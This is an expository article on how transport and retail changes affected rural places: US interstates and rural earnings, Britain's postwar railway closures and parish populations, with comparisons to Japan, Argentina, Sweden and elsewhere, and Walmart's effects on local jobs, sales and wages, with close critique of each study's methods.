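Rephann and Isserman's study does not settle the matter, because accounts of its findings seem to conflict. Thompson writes that they found no change in total earnings or population in adjacent counties, although retail earnings there fell. A Michigan State University summary reports "detrimental effects" in those counties, which may refer to the same retail losses.

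This evidence does not show whether the extra jobs in interstate counties were new. Frye says his estimates are relative effects and cannot separate growth from relocation.

### Counties that depended on farming

Anand's *Interstate Access & Employment Growth*, a later analysis of Frye's job data, raises doubts about whether the average interstate county benefited at all. It compared counties within 25 kilometers of an interstate with the rest. From 1953 to 2010–2014, employment grew by over a third more in the nearby counties than in the rest. But the nearby counties were larger to begin with and may already have been growing faster.

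To find a fairer comparison, Anand looked for an element of chance in how the system was planned. According to a 1944 report, planners grouped cities by their 1940 population and gave priority to those above 50,000. The probability of getting an interstate jumps by about 20 percentage points at that threshold. A county with 51,000 people is much like one with 49,000, so which of them the planners chose to connect was close to random. That choice also determined which rural counties the road would cross on its way there.

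Some rural counties were always more likely than others to be on a route. Anand removes this advantage with a method called recentering, which subtracts a county's expected value from its actual value of 1 (on the route) or 0 (off it). Suppose planners would certainly connect three cities, and two more are near the threshold. Each of those two could be in or out, so there are four possible networks. A county that is on the route in only one of the four has an expected value of 0.25. Its recentered value is 0.75 if that network is chosen and −0.25 otherwise. A county between two of the certain cities is on the route in all four, so its recentered value is always zero and it contributes nothing to the comparison. Anand applied this method to the whole country with 50 simulated networks.

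Little about the highway system was random, so the method discards most of the differences in highway access. The recentered instrument explains about 1.3 percent of the variation in which counties got access. The resulting estimates for all counties are too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the large effect found in the plain comparison.

Anand found that interstate access raised employment in counties where farming and other primary industries had provided more than 20 percent of jobs in 1950, and that the effect grew over the decades. In the other counties, the effect was close to zero. Anand suggests this is because farm-related jobs tend to stay near the farms when transport gets cheaper, while factories and offices can move toward larger cities.

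That explanation is plausible but untested. Between 1950 and 1990, the share of jobs in primary industries fell by 31 percentage points in counties near an interstate and by 32 points elsewhere, so the roads do not seem to have slowed or sped up the move out of farming. Anand also chose the farming split after considering several reasons why counties might differ, and a researcher who tries several splits is more likely to find a significant one by chance, so the result needs a test on other data. It does not contradict Rephann and Isserman's finding about remote counties, since many farming counties lay on busy routes between cities.

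### The people born in rural counties

County totals measure changes in a place, so they cannot show whether an interstate helped the people who lived there before it was built. If local children used the road to reach a university and then a job in Chicago, their gains would appear in Chicago's figures.

*The Long-Run Effects of Interstate Highways on Rural America* (Kim, Anders and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following people from their county of birth. It linked Social Security records to the 2000 census and to yearly Census Bureau surveys from 2005 to 2019. The sample contains about 8.5 million people born between 1935 and 1955 in 2,793 rural counties, 1,087 of which had an interstate by 1993. A person counts as exposed if their birth county got an interstate, wherever they later lived.

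The instrument is the 1947 highway plan. After adjusting for state and year of birth, counties on the plan were 68 percentage points more likely to get an interstate. People born in those counties were 1.1 points more likely to finish a bachelor's degree. Dividing 1.1 by 0.68 gives an effect of about 1.6 points for the interstate itself. The other estimates are calculated the same way.

| Outcome in adulthood | Average without an interstate | Estimated effect of an interstate |
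|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $44,350 | +$1,960 |
| Hourly wage | $31.07 | +$0.79 |
| Unemployed | 2.0% | −0.06 points |
| Bachelor's degree | 20.6% | +1.6 points |
| Moved away from birth county | 73.2% | −2.0 points |
| Moved to a county with an interstate | 43.3% | +3.4 points |
| Moved from a rural to an urban county | 25.9% | +1.9 points |
| Works in agriculture | 2.4% | −0.5 points |

The income gain is 4.4 percent, equal to almost two-fifths of the gap between urban and rural incomes in 1940. Unemployment fell only slightly. Kim and colleagues describe a 5 percent fall, but their detailed results show a fall of about 3 percent of the already low rate.

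People born in highway counties were less likely to leave, but more likely to end up in a city or in another county with an interstate. Kim and colleagues suggest that better local jobs kept some people at home, while the road helped others reach better opportunities elsewhere. Part of the rise in moves to other interstate counties may simply reflect geography, since the next county along the highway also has an interstate.

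### Stayers, movers and older workers

People who stayed in their birth county and people who left both seem to have gained. The estimated increase in income is about $3,660 (7 percent) for those who stayed and about $2,160 (3 percent) for those who left. Both figures are larger than the overall estimate of $1,960 because this breakdown covers only about 4.7 million people, apparently those with recorded jobs, whose average income was higher.

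The comparison between stayers and movers is less reliable than the overall result because the highway itself changed who stayed. If a capable manager who would have left for the city instead takes a job at a new distribution center near home, the average income of stayers in that county rises even if nobody else there earns more. Kim and colleagues therefore treat these figures as associations, though the figures do make it unlikely that people gained only by leaving.

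The estimated gain is about $2,470 for people who were under 13 when the interstate opened in their birth county and $1,540 for those who were older. For people who were 30 or over, it is only $73. A child could stay in school longer or choose a different trade because of the road, while a 35-year-old with a mortgage and a settled occupation had fewer ways to benefit.

But the estimate for the oldest group is very imprecise, with a standard error of $986. The sample sizes imply that only about 400,000 people were 30 or over when their county's interstate opened. The data are still compatible with an effect of nearly $2,000, the same as the overall average. So although Kim and colleagues did not detect a benefit for established workers, there may have been one.

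### How far to trust the 1947 plan

These results depend on the assumption that the 1947 plan affected people's later lives only through the highways. Frye tested the plan on his national set of counties and found that those on planned routes already had faster job growth between 1930 and 1954, before the interstates came. He found no such difference for counties on the older Pershing map, which was one of his reasons for using it instead.

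His test included urban counties, where planners had the most reason to follow growth, so it may not apply to a rural sample. Kim and colleagues report no meaningful difference in trends between planned and unplanned rural counties from 1940 to 1950. But the planned counties were already better off in 1940, with manufacturing wages 8 percent higher and homes worth 15 percent more. About 4 percent of their residents had finished college, compared with 3 percent in the unplanned counties. Children born in the planned counties might therefore have earned more than other children even if no highway had been built.

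Adjusting for such differences reduces the estimated benefit. When Kim and colleagues account for population density and distance to the nearest metropolitan area, the income gain drops from $1,960 to about $1,500. It shrinks further when they add the local mix of jobs in 1940, and substantially when they add the share of people who had finished high school. They argue that educated counties were better able to take advantage of a highway. But the estimate would also shrink if people from educated counties earned more regardless of highways.

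The result for older workers is only modest evidence against this second explanation, because the estimate for that group is so imprecise. People who were over 30 when the road arrived had also grown up in the planned counties, so if those counties had merely been better places to grow up, these people should have had higher incomes too. The interstates probably raised the incomes of people born along them, but $1,960 may overstate the gain.

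### What public county data would have shown

Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with public data from the 2000 census, which records where people lived that year but not which county they were born in. They say this version shows no significant effect, so researchers without linked records would have missed the gains. They argue that people who moved into highway counties earned less and lowered the average, while some successful locals had left and were counted elsewhere.

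The paper's own figures don't support the claim that public data show no effect. Its estimates from public data include a gain of $2,464 in income per resident, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Elsewhere, the paper divides $1,960 by this figure to conclude that about 80 percent of the county's income gain went to people born there. It attributes the rest to newcomers with higher earnings, which contradicts the explanation that newcomers diluted the average.

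The 80 percent figure is also unreliable because it is a ratio of two numbers that describe different groups of people. The $1,960 is an average over everyone born in these counties, and nearly three-quarters of people born in rural counties had moved away. A nurse born in a highway county who works in Denver raises that average without adding to her home county's income.

A gain of $2,464 per resident could mean that locals became better off or that richer people moved in, so the case for linked records does not depend on this claim.

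### Bypassed towns within highway counties

All these studies compare counties that had an interstate with counties that did not, or people born in each. They do not compare towns on the new road with towns it bypassed. A town that lost its through traffic to an exit three miles away is usually in a county with an interstate, so the county average combines the town's losses with the gains from any businesses that opened at the exit.

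Suppose a county has 10,000 jobs, including 1,500 in a town on the old highway. When the interstate opens, the town loses 300 jobs, while new warehouses and truck stops elsewhere in the county add 900. A county study would show a gain of 600 jobs, or 6 percent, even though the town lost a fifth of its jobs. The Kansas and Texas studies of bypassed towns found such local losses mainly in travel businesses and retail sales, but most of those towns were on ordinary highways rather than interstates.

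A bypassed town can also be in a county without an interstate. If a new interstate in the next county drew drivers away from an older road, motels on the older road lost customers, and their county is classified in the data as a neighbor. Some of the losses that Chandra and Thompson measured in neighboring counties may have begun this way. County-level earnings data cannot distinguish these losses from those of shops whose local customers started driving to the next county.

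## The closure of Britain's railway lines

While the interstates gave rural counties a faster link to the cities, Britain removed such links after the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1980, the nationalized railway closed about 13,000 of its 31,000 kilometers of line and 3,700 of its 6,400 stations.

By the early 1960s the railway was losing more than £100 million a year. Gibbons and colleagues attribute the losses to competition from buses and other road transport, poor management, failed investment and the surplus of lines that private companies had built in the nineteenth century.

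The closures began before Richard Beeching, the chairman of the British Railways Board, published his first report in 1963, though many people blame him for them. In it, he proposed closing about 2,400 stations and 5,000 route miles and cutting nearly 67,700 railway jobs over three years, according to Railway-News' *Reverse Beeching*. He expected to save up to £18 million a year, less than a fifth of what the railway was losing. A second report, in 1965, set out which trunk routes to keep and develop.

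Other countries also closed lines, though usually fewer. Germany's network has shrunk by almost 15,000 kilometers, or nearly 30 percent, since 1955. The ifo Institute's *Make Rural Areas of Germany Accessible by Reactivating Rail Lines* (2021) reports that the closures were equally extensive in the east and the west.

### Measuring access to trains

Many British places kept their railway line but lost their station, so a count of closed track would miss much of the damage. In their 2018 working paper, Gibbons and colleagues instead calculated a form of market access for about 13,000 parishes, which had an average of 3,700 residents in 1951:

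rail access of a parish = the sum, over its three nearest stations, of the station's connections ÷ √(travel time to the station)

A station's connections are the sum of 1 ÷ √(rail time in minutes) over all other open stations. A station 25 minutes away by train adds 1/5, and one 100 minutes away adds 1/10.

Suppose a parish has stations 16, 25 and 36 minutes away, all with equally good connections. Its access is proportional to 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 0.617. If the nearest station closes and the third-nearest is now 49 minutes away, the sum falls to 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7, or 0.510, a 17 percent loss of access. The parish would lose more if closures elsewhere also left the remaining stations with fewer connections.

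The index holds travel speeds at their 1950s levels, so only closures can change it. It calculates the trip to the station at 20 kilometers an hour and adds 12 minutes, because most people went by bus or bicycle. It leaves out timetables, so a line with two trains a day counts as much as one with twenty. It also cannot separate passengers from freight, and some of the effect attributed to it may come from the loss of railway jobs.

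### Places that were already shrinking

One objection is that the places that lost their trains were declining anyway. This is partly true, since the fifth of parishes that lost the least access had been growing faster than the rest before 1951.

To separate the effect of the closures from earlier decline, Gibbons and colleagues used each parish's population history since 1901 to predict how much rail access it would lose. They ranked the parishes by that prediction and compared each one with the next. If two parishes with nearly the same history lost different amounts of access, earlier decline is unlikely to explain why their populations later diverged.

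This adjustment made little difference. Population changed by 0.37 percent for each 1 percent change in access without the adjustment, and by 0.32 percent with it. Other ways of adjusting for earlier trends gave 0.29 to 0.32 percent. Population history explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how much access parishes lost, so the closures were only loosely related to earlier decline.

Matching on the past cannot account for trouble that began after 1951, such as a mine closure. But the elasticity stayed at about 0.3 when Gibbons and colleagues compared parishes within the same 20-kilometer square, which rules out a regional slump as the explanation. It was also about 0.3 when they controlled for distance from large cities and for the New Towns, where the government was planning rapid growth.

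The 474 stations that Beeching listed but the railway kept open provide a further test of whether the closures caused the decline. In 1981, parishes that lost their nearest station had about 13 percent fewer people than otherwise expected, while those whose nearest station was listed but survived had 3 percent fewer. That suggests the closures caused most of the loss. But when Gibbons and colleagues measured the change in distance to the nearest station, a proposed closure had more than half the effect of a real one, so a good part of the decline might have happened anyway.

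The surviving stations are an imperfect comparison. Many were in remote areas with few roads, in constituencies the governing party held by a slim majority, or in places with powerful local lobbies. Some of their lines also ran fewer trains afterward, which could have driven people away.

### Predicting closures from the map

Gibbons and colleagues also based instruments on the shape of the network. The 1965 plan favored trunk routes, so they used the 1950 map to find the shortest routes linking London and all other districts with at least 80,000 people, and treated every other line as non-trunk. The first instrument is a parish's proximity to a non-trunk line, because parishes near those lines were more likely to lose access. The second is the length of east–west line in a parish. The surviving trunk routes mostly ran north–south toward London, so east–west lines were more likely to close.

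| Method | Elasticity of population | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on population history | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Distance from non-trunk lines | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Length of east–west line | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Both instruments together | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the instruments give higher figures because the access index is noisy, which pulls the matching estimate toward zero. They conclude that the matching estimate of 0.32 is probably conservative. But parishes away from the trunk routes may also have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to trains, and the planners chose those routes partly by where they expected traffic to grow. The first instrument's estimate, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from almost zero to 1.6. The instruments support the finding that closures reduced population, but they give little indication of how much.

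### From lost access to lost population

An elasticity of 0.32 corresponds to the study's headline figure of a 3 percent fall in population for a 10 percent loss of access. The parish in the example above lost 17 percent of its access, leaving 0.826 of the original level. Raising 0.826 to the power 0.32 gives about 0.94, so a village that would otherwise have had 1,000 people in 1981 would have about 940.

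From 1951 to 1981, population grew by about 25 percent in the fifth of parishes that lost the least rail access and barely changed in the fifth that lost the most. Most hard-hit parishes did not empty. After adjusting for earlier trends, the gaps were as follows.

| Fifth of parishes, by access lost | Population in 1981 compared with the least affected fifth |
|---|---|
| Most affected | −24% |
| Second | −17% |
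| Third | −10% |
| Fourth | −6% |

The elasticity becomes unreliable for very large losses of access. By the same formula, a 50 percent loss lowers population by 20 percent and a 90 percent loss lowers it by 52 percent. A complete loss would reduce the population to zero, but villages without trains still have residents. Multiplying the loss by 0.32 instead would give a 32 percent fall for a complete loss, but the data don't support that figure either.

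So many stations closed that even the least affected parish lost 56 percent of its access on this index, and the average loss was 71 percent. With no unaffected parishes to use as a comparison, the estimate comes from comparing parishes that lost more with parishes that lost less. It ranges from 0.09 when the index includes only the nearest station to 0.36 when it includes the nearest four. The gap between the most and least affected fifths of parishes is 24 to 26 percent in every version, so it is the safer number to use.

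Losing access to the rail network because nearby stations closed did much more harm than losing it because of closures elsewhere on the network, with elasticities of 0.42 and 0.14 respectively. This helps explain why people remember the closures mainly as a rural problem, although towns that kept their stations also lost connections.

### Where the population went

These effects are relative, so some of the people missing from the villages were living elsewhere in Britain. Gibbons and colleagues used their estimates to calculate where people would have lived in 2001 without the closures, keeping the national population fixed. London's commuting area would have had 9 percent fewer people, according to their summary of the work, and Birmingham, Manchester and Glasgow would also have been smaller. But the working paper's totals for London, 8.2 million with the closures and 7.8 million without,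 differ by only 5 percent.

Their estimate of the national productivity loss is much more speculative. Earlier research suggests that productivity falls by at most about 0.5 percent when access to other people and firms falls by 10 percent. Assuming that access fell by 40 percent on average, they estimate a direct productivity loss of 2 percent. Larger cities would have offset 0.2 percentage points of this, leaving a net loss of 1.8 percent. They did not measure productivity, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

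### Fewer skilled workers and an older population

The closures also changed who lived in the affected places. Gibbons and colleagues used about 1,470 local government districts in England and Wales here, because the parish records gave only total population. If a district lost about a quarter more of its rail access than the average district, it had, for a given total population, about 4 percent fewer men educated to age 20 or beyond and 3 percent more people aged 65 or over. It also had fewer professionals and managers and more workers in partly skilled jobs. In the published version, Gibbons and colleagues report that the closures also reduced local jobs.

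The same district would also have roughly 8 percent fewer people overall, so it would have about 11 percent fewer educated men but only 5 percent fewer older people. Its age structure would change only slightly. If 15 percent of residents would otherwise have been 65 or over, the share would rise to about 15.4 percent. The published version describes a smaller share of young people, but in the working paper the share of children under 15 hardly changed, and the loss was among people of working age.

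The worst-hit places may have lost far more educated people. In a preliminary 2017 draft, Gibbons and colleagues found 10 to 13 percent fewer highly qualified people in the two most affected fifths of districts than in the least affected fifth, and smaller effects elsewhere.

A population count doesn't show how much such losses matter, because it falls by one whether an engineer or a pensioner leaves. The engineer's wage supports more local spending, and an employer who needs engineers has less reason to open in the town after one leaves. Michaels's finding on American highways is consistent with this, since better roads raised demand for skilled workers only in counties that already had many of them.

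The British figures cannot show whether skilled people left or stopped arriving, because individual census records stay confidential for 100 years. More direct evidence on migration comes from Japan. *Analysis on the Impact of Abolishing Local Railways on Social Population Change* (Uemura, Matsunaka and Oba, 2022) matched areas around stations that closed between 1981 and 1990 with similar areas whose stations stayed open, and compared net migration (arrivals minus departures) for each age group.

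Closures worsened net migration among children who were 10 to 14 at the start, adults in their thirties and people in their sixties. Over a longer period, they also worsened it among people who had started in their twenties and fifties. The results for the first two groups are consistent with families moving because a teenager can no longer take the train to high school. But the losses among people in their sixties suggest that some older residents leave too.

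### Whether roads made up for the trains

One argument for closing railways was that cars and buses would replace them. Britain opened its first motorway in 1958 and built many more over the next two decades. Gibbons and colleagues found that better motorway access raised a parish's population, with an elasticity of 0.26, close to the one for rail. But the gains mostly went to places other than those that had lost railways, as there was almost no relationship between how much rail access a parish lost and how much road access it gained.

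Parishes that gained more road access lost less population from the closures. In the working paper's estimates, the rail elasticity is 0.60 for a parish with no improvement in road access and gets smaller as the improvement grows. Hardly any parish had no improvement, although the paper emphasizes that 0.60 is twice the main estimate. On average, road access roughly doubled, which brings the elasticity back to 0.31. For nearly all parishes it would lie between about 0.23 and 0.39. A 20 percent loss of rail access would then reduce the population by about 5 percent in a parish with good new roads and about 8 percent in one with poor roads.

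That doubling is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had no road map for 1950 and assumed that all traffic then moved at 30 kilometers an hour. They chose this assumption so that roads could explain as much of the population change as possible, but the estimated effect of the railway closures did not shrink.

Argentina went further than Britain in replacing rail with road, closing 10,000 kilometers of railway and building 18,000 kilometers of paved roads between 1960 and 1991. *Bimodal Transport Infrastructure and Regional Development* (Belmar and Gentile Passaro, 2021) estimates the effects using a cutoff that experts had applied when choosing which railway segments to review for closure. It finds that the closures reduced population and industrial production, and that the new roads increased neither.

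### Railway closures in other countries

Not every country shows the British pattern. Sagawa and Nakaya (2020), in *Impacts of Rail Line Abandonments on Temporal Change Rates of Regional Population*, studied Japanese municipalities along closed lines. Population there was already falling fast, and the closures did not speed up the decline or change the growth of income per person. This seems to contradict the study of Japanese station areas, but a municipality can be much larger than the area around a station, so its total population would not change if people moved a few kilometers to a better-connected part of the same municipality.

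France's rail network began to shrink after 1930, and from then on most population growth was in communes without a station, according to *Efficiency and shrinking in evolving networks* (2019). Those communes include ones that lost their station, so a simple comparison of communes with and without stations is weak evidence about the effect of closures. The growth figures do show that communes no longer needed a station to grow.

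The results were very different in a low-income rural setting where stations closed after 2011. *Stop That Train* (Coulibaly, 2025) compared areas that lost their station with nearby areas that had never had one. Household spending per person fell by 16 percent relative to the comparison areas, but Coulibaly found no sign that people moved away. Employment outside farming shrank by about a quarter, and workers moved into less productive work on family farms.

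In Britain, closures most visibly affected where people lived. The households Coulibaly studied, by contrast, could not easily afford to move, so they stayed and became poorer. A researcher who looked only at population would have missed the harm to them. A stable population after a shock can therefore mean either that a place has adapted or that its residents cannot afford to leave.

### What removing a link undoes

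Gibbons and colleagues compared their results with a study by Bogart and colleagues of the first British railways. Parishes that got a station between 1831 and 1841 grew by about 30 percentage points more than other parishes over thirty years, while those that lost their nearest station between 1951 and 1981 grew by about 13 points less. By this comparison, closing a station undid a little under half of the growth that came from opening one. If railways had simply moved people around, closing them might have returned each place to its earlier size.

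That fraction is rough, since the two studies used different methods and the railway was worth more in the 1830s, when the alternative was travelling by horse. But there are good reasons to expect that closing a railway only partly reverses the effects of opening it. *Spatial impacts of a massive rail disinvestment program*, whose opening London Reconnections reproduces, points out that a railway leads people to build houses and local infrastructure, which remain after the trains stop. Firms that settled near one another may also stay.

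In *Locomotives of local growth*, Berger and Enflo (2017) found that the Swedish towns connected by the first railways kept their population advantage through the twentieth century, even after the network had reached nearly all the other towns.

The losses also lasted. A 10 percent loss of rail access from the 1950–1980 closures was associated with about 3 percent less population in both 1991 and 2001 (an elasticity of 0.30), about the same as in 1981. Parishes that had lost 10 percent of their access lost a further half a percent of their population after 1991. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that busier roads or the shift from manufacturing to services may have made trains more valuable again, but they had no data to test either explanation.

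Reopening a station might bring people back, judging by evidence from new stations in Sweden. *The socioeconomic impact of train stations* (Rojas, Palmqvist and Camporeale, 2026) studied 44 stations that opened between 1995 and 2015. After twenty years, the population was 18 percent higher than in comparison areas, and the working-age population was 22 percent higher. Average earned income did not change significantly, and unemployment was 2.7 percentage points higher.

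In an interview in *Clear population growth seen in places that have gained rail services* (Erling, 2026), Palmqvist concludes that the stations moved people around within their regions without making the regions more productive. He warns that the margins of error are wide, especially in comparisons between richer and poorer places, so the results are a poor guide to what one new station would do.

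British campaigners are more optimistic. Williams (2026), writing for a group that wants more lines reopened, points out in *The Beeching legacy and the case for rail expansion* that passenger numbers on the restored Dartmoor line beat the forecasts. These figures do not show whether anyone moved to the area or found work there. Gibbons and colleagues think it "probably far-fetched" that reopening large parts of the old network would relieve pressure on Britain's crowded areas, because so much travel is now by road.

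## Walmart and other big-box stores

A local shop can lose customers when a new road makes it cheaper to reach a rival. A big-box store has a similar effect without any change to the roads, because it sells goods from distant suppliers at prices low enough to justify the drive. In the earlier furniture example, a $30 cut in the price of the next town's sofa would have led the household to buy it, just as the $30 saving on the trip did.

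Walmart opened its first store in Arkansas in 1962 and had reached all 48 contiguous states by 1995. Its early discount stores sold clothes, toys, hardware and household goods. In 1988 it introduced the Supercenter, which adds a full grocery shop and typically employs 350 people or more. Wiltshire (2023) calculates in *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power* that Walmart added over a million workers between 1990 and 2005, half of the growth in American retail employment.

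### Host towns and their neighbors in Iowa

Walmart came to Iowa in 1983, and local merchants asked Kenneth Stone, an economist at Iowa State University, what to expect. Stone (1995), in *Competing with the Discount Mass Merchandisers*, used sales tax records to track 34 towns of 5,000 to 30,000 people that got a Walmart, along with towns of similar size that did not. His measure is the pull factor:

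pull factor = a town's retail sales per resident ÷ the state's retail sales per resident

A town with a pull factor of 1.5 sells enough to serve 1.5 times its population. The table shows the average change in pull factor five years after a Walmart opened.

| Type of business | Towns with a Walmart | Similar towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| General merchandise (including Walmart) | +43.6% | −12.9% |
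| Home furnishings | +8.7% | −16.9% |
| Restaurants and bars | +3.2% | −7.9% |
| Food stores | −5.1% | +9.4% |
| Building materials | −12.7% | −20.8% |
| Specialty stores | −13.9% | −20.6% |
| Clothing | −17.9% | −13.1% |
| All retail | +6.0% | −10.4% |

Walmart drew shoppers from the surrounding area, and some of them also bought furniture or a meal in town. Host-town shops that sold the same goods as Walmart lost sales. In the average host town, which had about 15,000 people, total yearly sales were $8 million higher after three years. Stone estimated that the Walmart sold $20 million, so other businesses in the town sold $12 million less. Existing general merchandise stores accounted for about 70 percent of that drop.

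Smaller towns nearby did worst. Among towns with fewer than 5,000 people, sales fell by 25 percent over five years in those within 20 miles of a Walmart and by 18 percent in those further away. Because small towns across Iowa were losing trade, the difference between these declines is a better guide to Walmart's effect than the full 25 percent. It is still a rough guide, since the more distant towns may also have lost customers to Walmart.

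The pull factor shows only how sales were divided among places. Its population-weighted average across the state is always 1, so some places must appear to lose when others gain, even if sales are growing everywhere. Stone assumed that total sales were roughly fixed in a state with little population growth, but the pull factor cannot be used to test that assumption.

Many host towns lost part of their advantage as Walmart opened more stores. Nine of the 34 ended up with a smaller pull factor than before their store arrived. In Independence, the pull factor for general merchandise peaked at 2.57 in 1990 and fell by 23 percent over the next three years, after Walmarts opened about 25 miles away on either side. Refusing the store would not have protected the town's shops. *Monopsony Power and Poverty* (Lehner, Parolin and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1989 New York Times article in which a local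 explains that Walmart had threatened to build in a nearby town instead.

Over a longer period, the towns without a Walmart did better than the five-year figures suggest. Iowa State University's *ISU economists study Iowa communities 15 years before and after Wal-Mart* (2012) describes a later study by Stone and Georgeanne Artz of 28 towns with a Walmart and 22 without one that had seemed feasible sites. Over 15 years, sales rose moderately in the Walmart towns and largely stabilized in the others, most of which had attracted a regional chain store and a good grocery. Sales in towns with fewer than 2,500 people fell by 30 percent. Stone says small towns' sales were already declining before Walmart came, mainly because larger cities had built shopping malls.

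### The dispute over retail jobs

Large retailers sell more per employee than small ones, so a county can keep its total sales and still lose jobs. Two national studies disagreed about whether Walmart caused such losses. *Job Creation or Destruction* (Basker, 2005) found that a new Walmart added 100 retail jobs to its county in the first year, of which 50 remained after five years. The store also eliminated about 20 wholesale jobs, because Walmart does its own distribution. *The effects of Wal-Mart on local labor markets* (Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella, 2008) estimated that each store reduced retail employment by about 150 jobs.

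The studies disagreed because they accounted differently for how Walmart chose its locations. If Walmart favored counties where retail was about to grow, a simple comparison would attribute jobs to its stores that would have appeared anyway. Neumark and colleagues found some evidence of this for the early 1980s, when stores were more likely to open in counties where retail employment had been growing faster. For later years, their estimates were too imprecise to show whether this was still the case.

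Basker used the planned date of each opening as her instrument, which she worked out from the numbers Walmart assigns to stores at the planning stage. This helps with delays and errors in the recorded dates. But Neumark and colleagues object that the planned dates may carry the same bias as the actual ones, because Walmart presumably planned its stores for the same promising counties where it built them.

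Neumark and colleagues based their own instrument on Walmart's gradual spread from its headquarters in Benton County, Arkansas. Walmart wanted each store within a day's drive of a warehouse, so it mostly opened stores near Benton County first. The researchers grouped counties by distance from Benton County into bands, most of them 100 miles wide. They then checked whether retail employment across a whole band grew more slowly in the years when Walmart was expanding there, regardless of which counties in the band got stores.

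This changed the result from a gain of about 40 jobs per store in the simple comparison to a loss of 146, with a range of roughly 50 to 240 jobs lost at two standard errors either side. An average Walmart employed about 360 people, so a net loss of about 150 means that other retailers employed about 510 fewer people, or 1.4 fewer retail jobs elsewhere for each Walmart worker.

Neumark and colleagues put the loss at 2.7 percent of retail employment, based on an average of about 5,660 retail jobs per county. A few very large counties raise that average, and the median county had only about 1,100. If a store in a county that size also eliminated 150 jobs, retail employment would fall by nearly 14 percent.

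In *When Good Instruments Go Bad*, Basker (2007) replied that an earlier version of this method also implied a large effect on manufacturing jobs, and that the pattern was much the same in counties with and without a Walmart. A store should have little effect on a county it never entered, so Basker concluded that something else probably caused the results. Any other change that spread outward from Arkansas at a similar pace would look like an effect of Walmart. The final version of the Neumark study allows each county its own trend, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Both sides' objections are reasonable, and neither estimate settles the question.

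### Counties that kept Walmart out

Wiltshire used local news reports and council minutes to identify 39 counties where Walmart tried to open a first Supercenter but local opposition stopped it during the study period. Bedford Township, Michigan, voted in 2003 against rezoning the land for a store. In Potsdam, New York, Walmart proposed a store in 1998, and residents delayed it until 2008.

He used these counties to build a synthetic control for each of more than 500 counties that got their first Supercenter between 1995 and 2000. The table shows the average effects five years after opening. His preferred estimates correct for remaining differences between each county and its synthetic control.

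| Outcome | Preferred estimate | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −3.1% | −1.8% |
| Total earnings, all workers | −4.3% | −1.6% |
| Retail jobs | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| Total earnings, retail workers | +4.4% | +0.7% |

Total employment did not change in the year the store opened but began to fall the year after. The loss of jobs is statistically significant. The loss of earnings is less certain because, by one of Wiltshire's three tests, a result like this would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

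Retail employment rose by nearly 2 percent in the opening year, and the gain peaked at 2.4 percent two years later. By the fifth year, it was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

Even the peak is small compared with the store's own staff, who equaled about 20 percent of retail employment in the average county. This is partly because Wiltshire gave more weight to populous counties, where one store accounts for a smaller share of retail jobs, and partly because some Supercenters replaced a Walmart discount store. The rest of the gap suggests that other retailers soon cut staff or hired fewer people.

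This comparison is better than either of the earlier ones, but residents of a county that can stop Walmart may have more money for lawyers or less need for cheap groceries. Such a county might have kept adding jobs for reasons other than keeping Walmart out. The median blocked county also had about 50 percent more people than the median county that got a Supercenter.

### Losses among local producers

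Most of the lost jobs were at firms that produce goods. Their employment fell by 5.6 percent and their total earnings by 8.8 percent, while employment in services other than retail hardly changed. This is surprising at first, because supermarkets and factories do not compete for customers.

Wiltshire's explanation is that local manufacturers had supplied the shops that lost trade to Walmart, which bought from its own suppliers elsewhere. Local firms that did sell to Walmart, such as bakeries, dairies and bottling plants, came under pressure to cut costs. He had no data on which firms supplied which shops, so he inferred this explanation from the pattern of job losses.

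Chinese imports are another possible cause. They eliminated many American factory jobs after 2001, and Wiltshire's data run to 2005. If the counties that got Supercenters were more vulnerable to imports than the counties that blocked the stores, his estimate of Walmart's effect would include some of those losses.

Wiltshire's estimates for separate industries also imply a total loss smaller than 3.1 percent. Retail provided roughly an eighth of all jobs in these counties. If goods producers provided a third, a 1.9 percent gain in retail, a 5.6 percent loss in goods and a 0.3 percent loss in other services would reduce total employment by about 1.8 percent. Wiltshire points out that these estimates need not add up exactly, because each uses slightly different counties and its own synthetic controls. But his estimate of the total loss without the correction is also 1.8 percent, so 2 to 3 percent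 is probably a fairer summary.

If Supercenters did harm local manufacturers, the manufacturing losses Basker pointed to are a weaker objection to the Neumark method than they first seemed. But that harm would not explain why counties without a Walmart showed the same pattern.

### Monopsony power and the minimum wage

Wiltshire also argues that Supercenters gained monopsony power, which let them pay less because workers had few other places to go. Suppose a store employs 100 people at $8 an hour, and each brings in $13 an hour. To attract one more worker, it must offer $8.05, and it has to pay everyone the same. The extra worker would cost $8.05 plus a 5-cent raise for each of the other 100, or $13.05 an hour. That is more than the $13 the worker would bring in, so the store does not hire.

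Now suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $9, at which 120 people would take the job. The store must pay everyone $9 anyway, so an extra worker costs only $9 and brings in $13, and the store hires all 120. In a competitive labor market, a higher minimum wage should not raise employment, so a rise would be a sign of monopsony power.

The federal minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $5.15 between October 1996 and September 1997. Wiltshire compared counties that already had a Supercenter with blocked counties that had none, all in states that followed the federal minimum. In 1997, total employment in the Supercenter counties was 4.7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. By 2001, total employment was 6.5 percent higher and retail employment 11 percent higher.

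Gains would be expected if Walmart had monopsony power, but these seem too large. A rise of 6.5 percent is more than twice the loss that Wiltshire attributes to the arrival of a Supercenter. In 1997, employment also grew faster outside retail than within it, although Walmart's power over pay should have been greatest in retail. The counties that got Supercenters early may have been growing faster for some other reason.

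His other main evidence is that Supercenters hired heavily without raising average retail pay. About 70 percent of Walmart's workers left each year, so the average Supercenter had hired more than 1,500 people by its fifth year. In a competitive market, that much hiring should push wages up.

But Wiltshire's preferred estimates conflict on whether it did. If total retail earnings rose by 4.4 percent and retail jobs by 1.9 percent, earnings per worker must have risen by about 2.5 percent, but he separately estimates that they fell by 1.4 percent. The estimates without the correction are more consistent with each other and suggest almost no change. None of these figures accounts for hours worked, so a shift toward part-time jobs could also have held down earnings per worker. Walmart probably had some power over local pay, but these results do not establish how much.

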